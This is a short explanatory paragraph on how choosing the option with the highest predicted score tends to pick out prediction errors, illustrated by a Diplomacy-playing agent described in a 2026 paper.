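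A selection rule can also favour the model's mistakes. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent playing the board game Diplomacy chose the move with the best predicted result, without knowing what the other players would do. As it considered more moves, the predicted gain from its chosen move grew but the real gain did not. The more options an agent compares, the more likely it is that the highest score comes from a prediction error.
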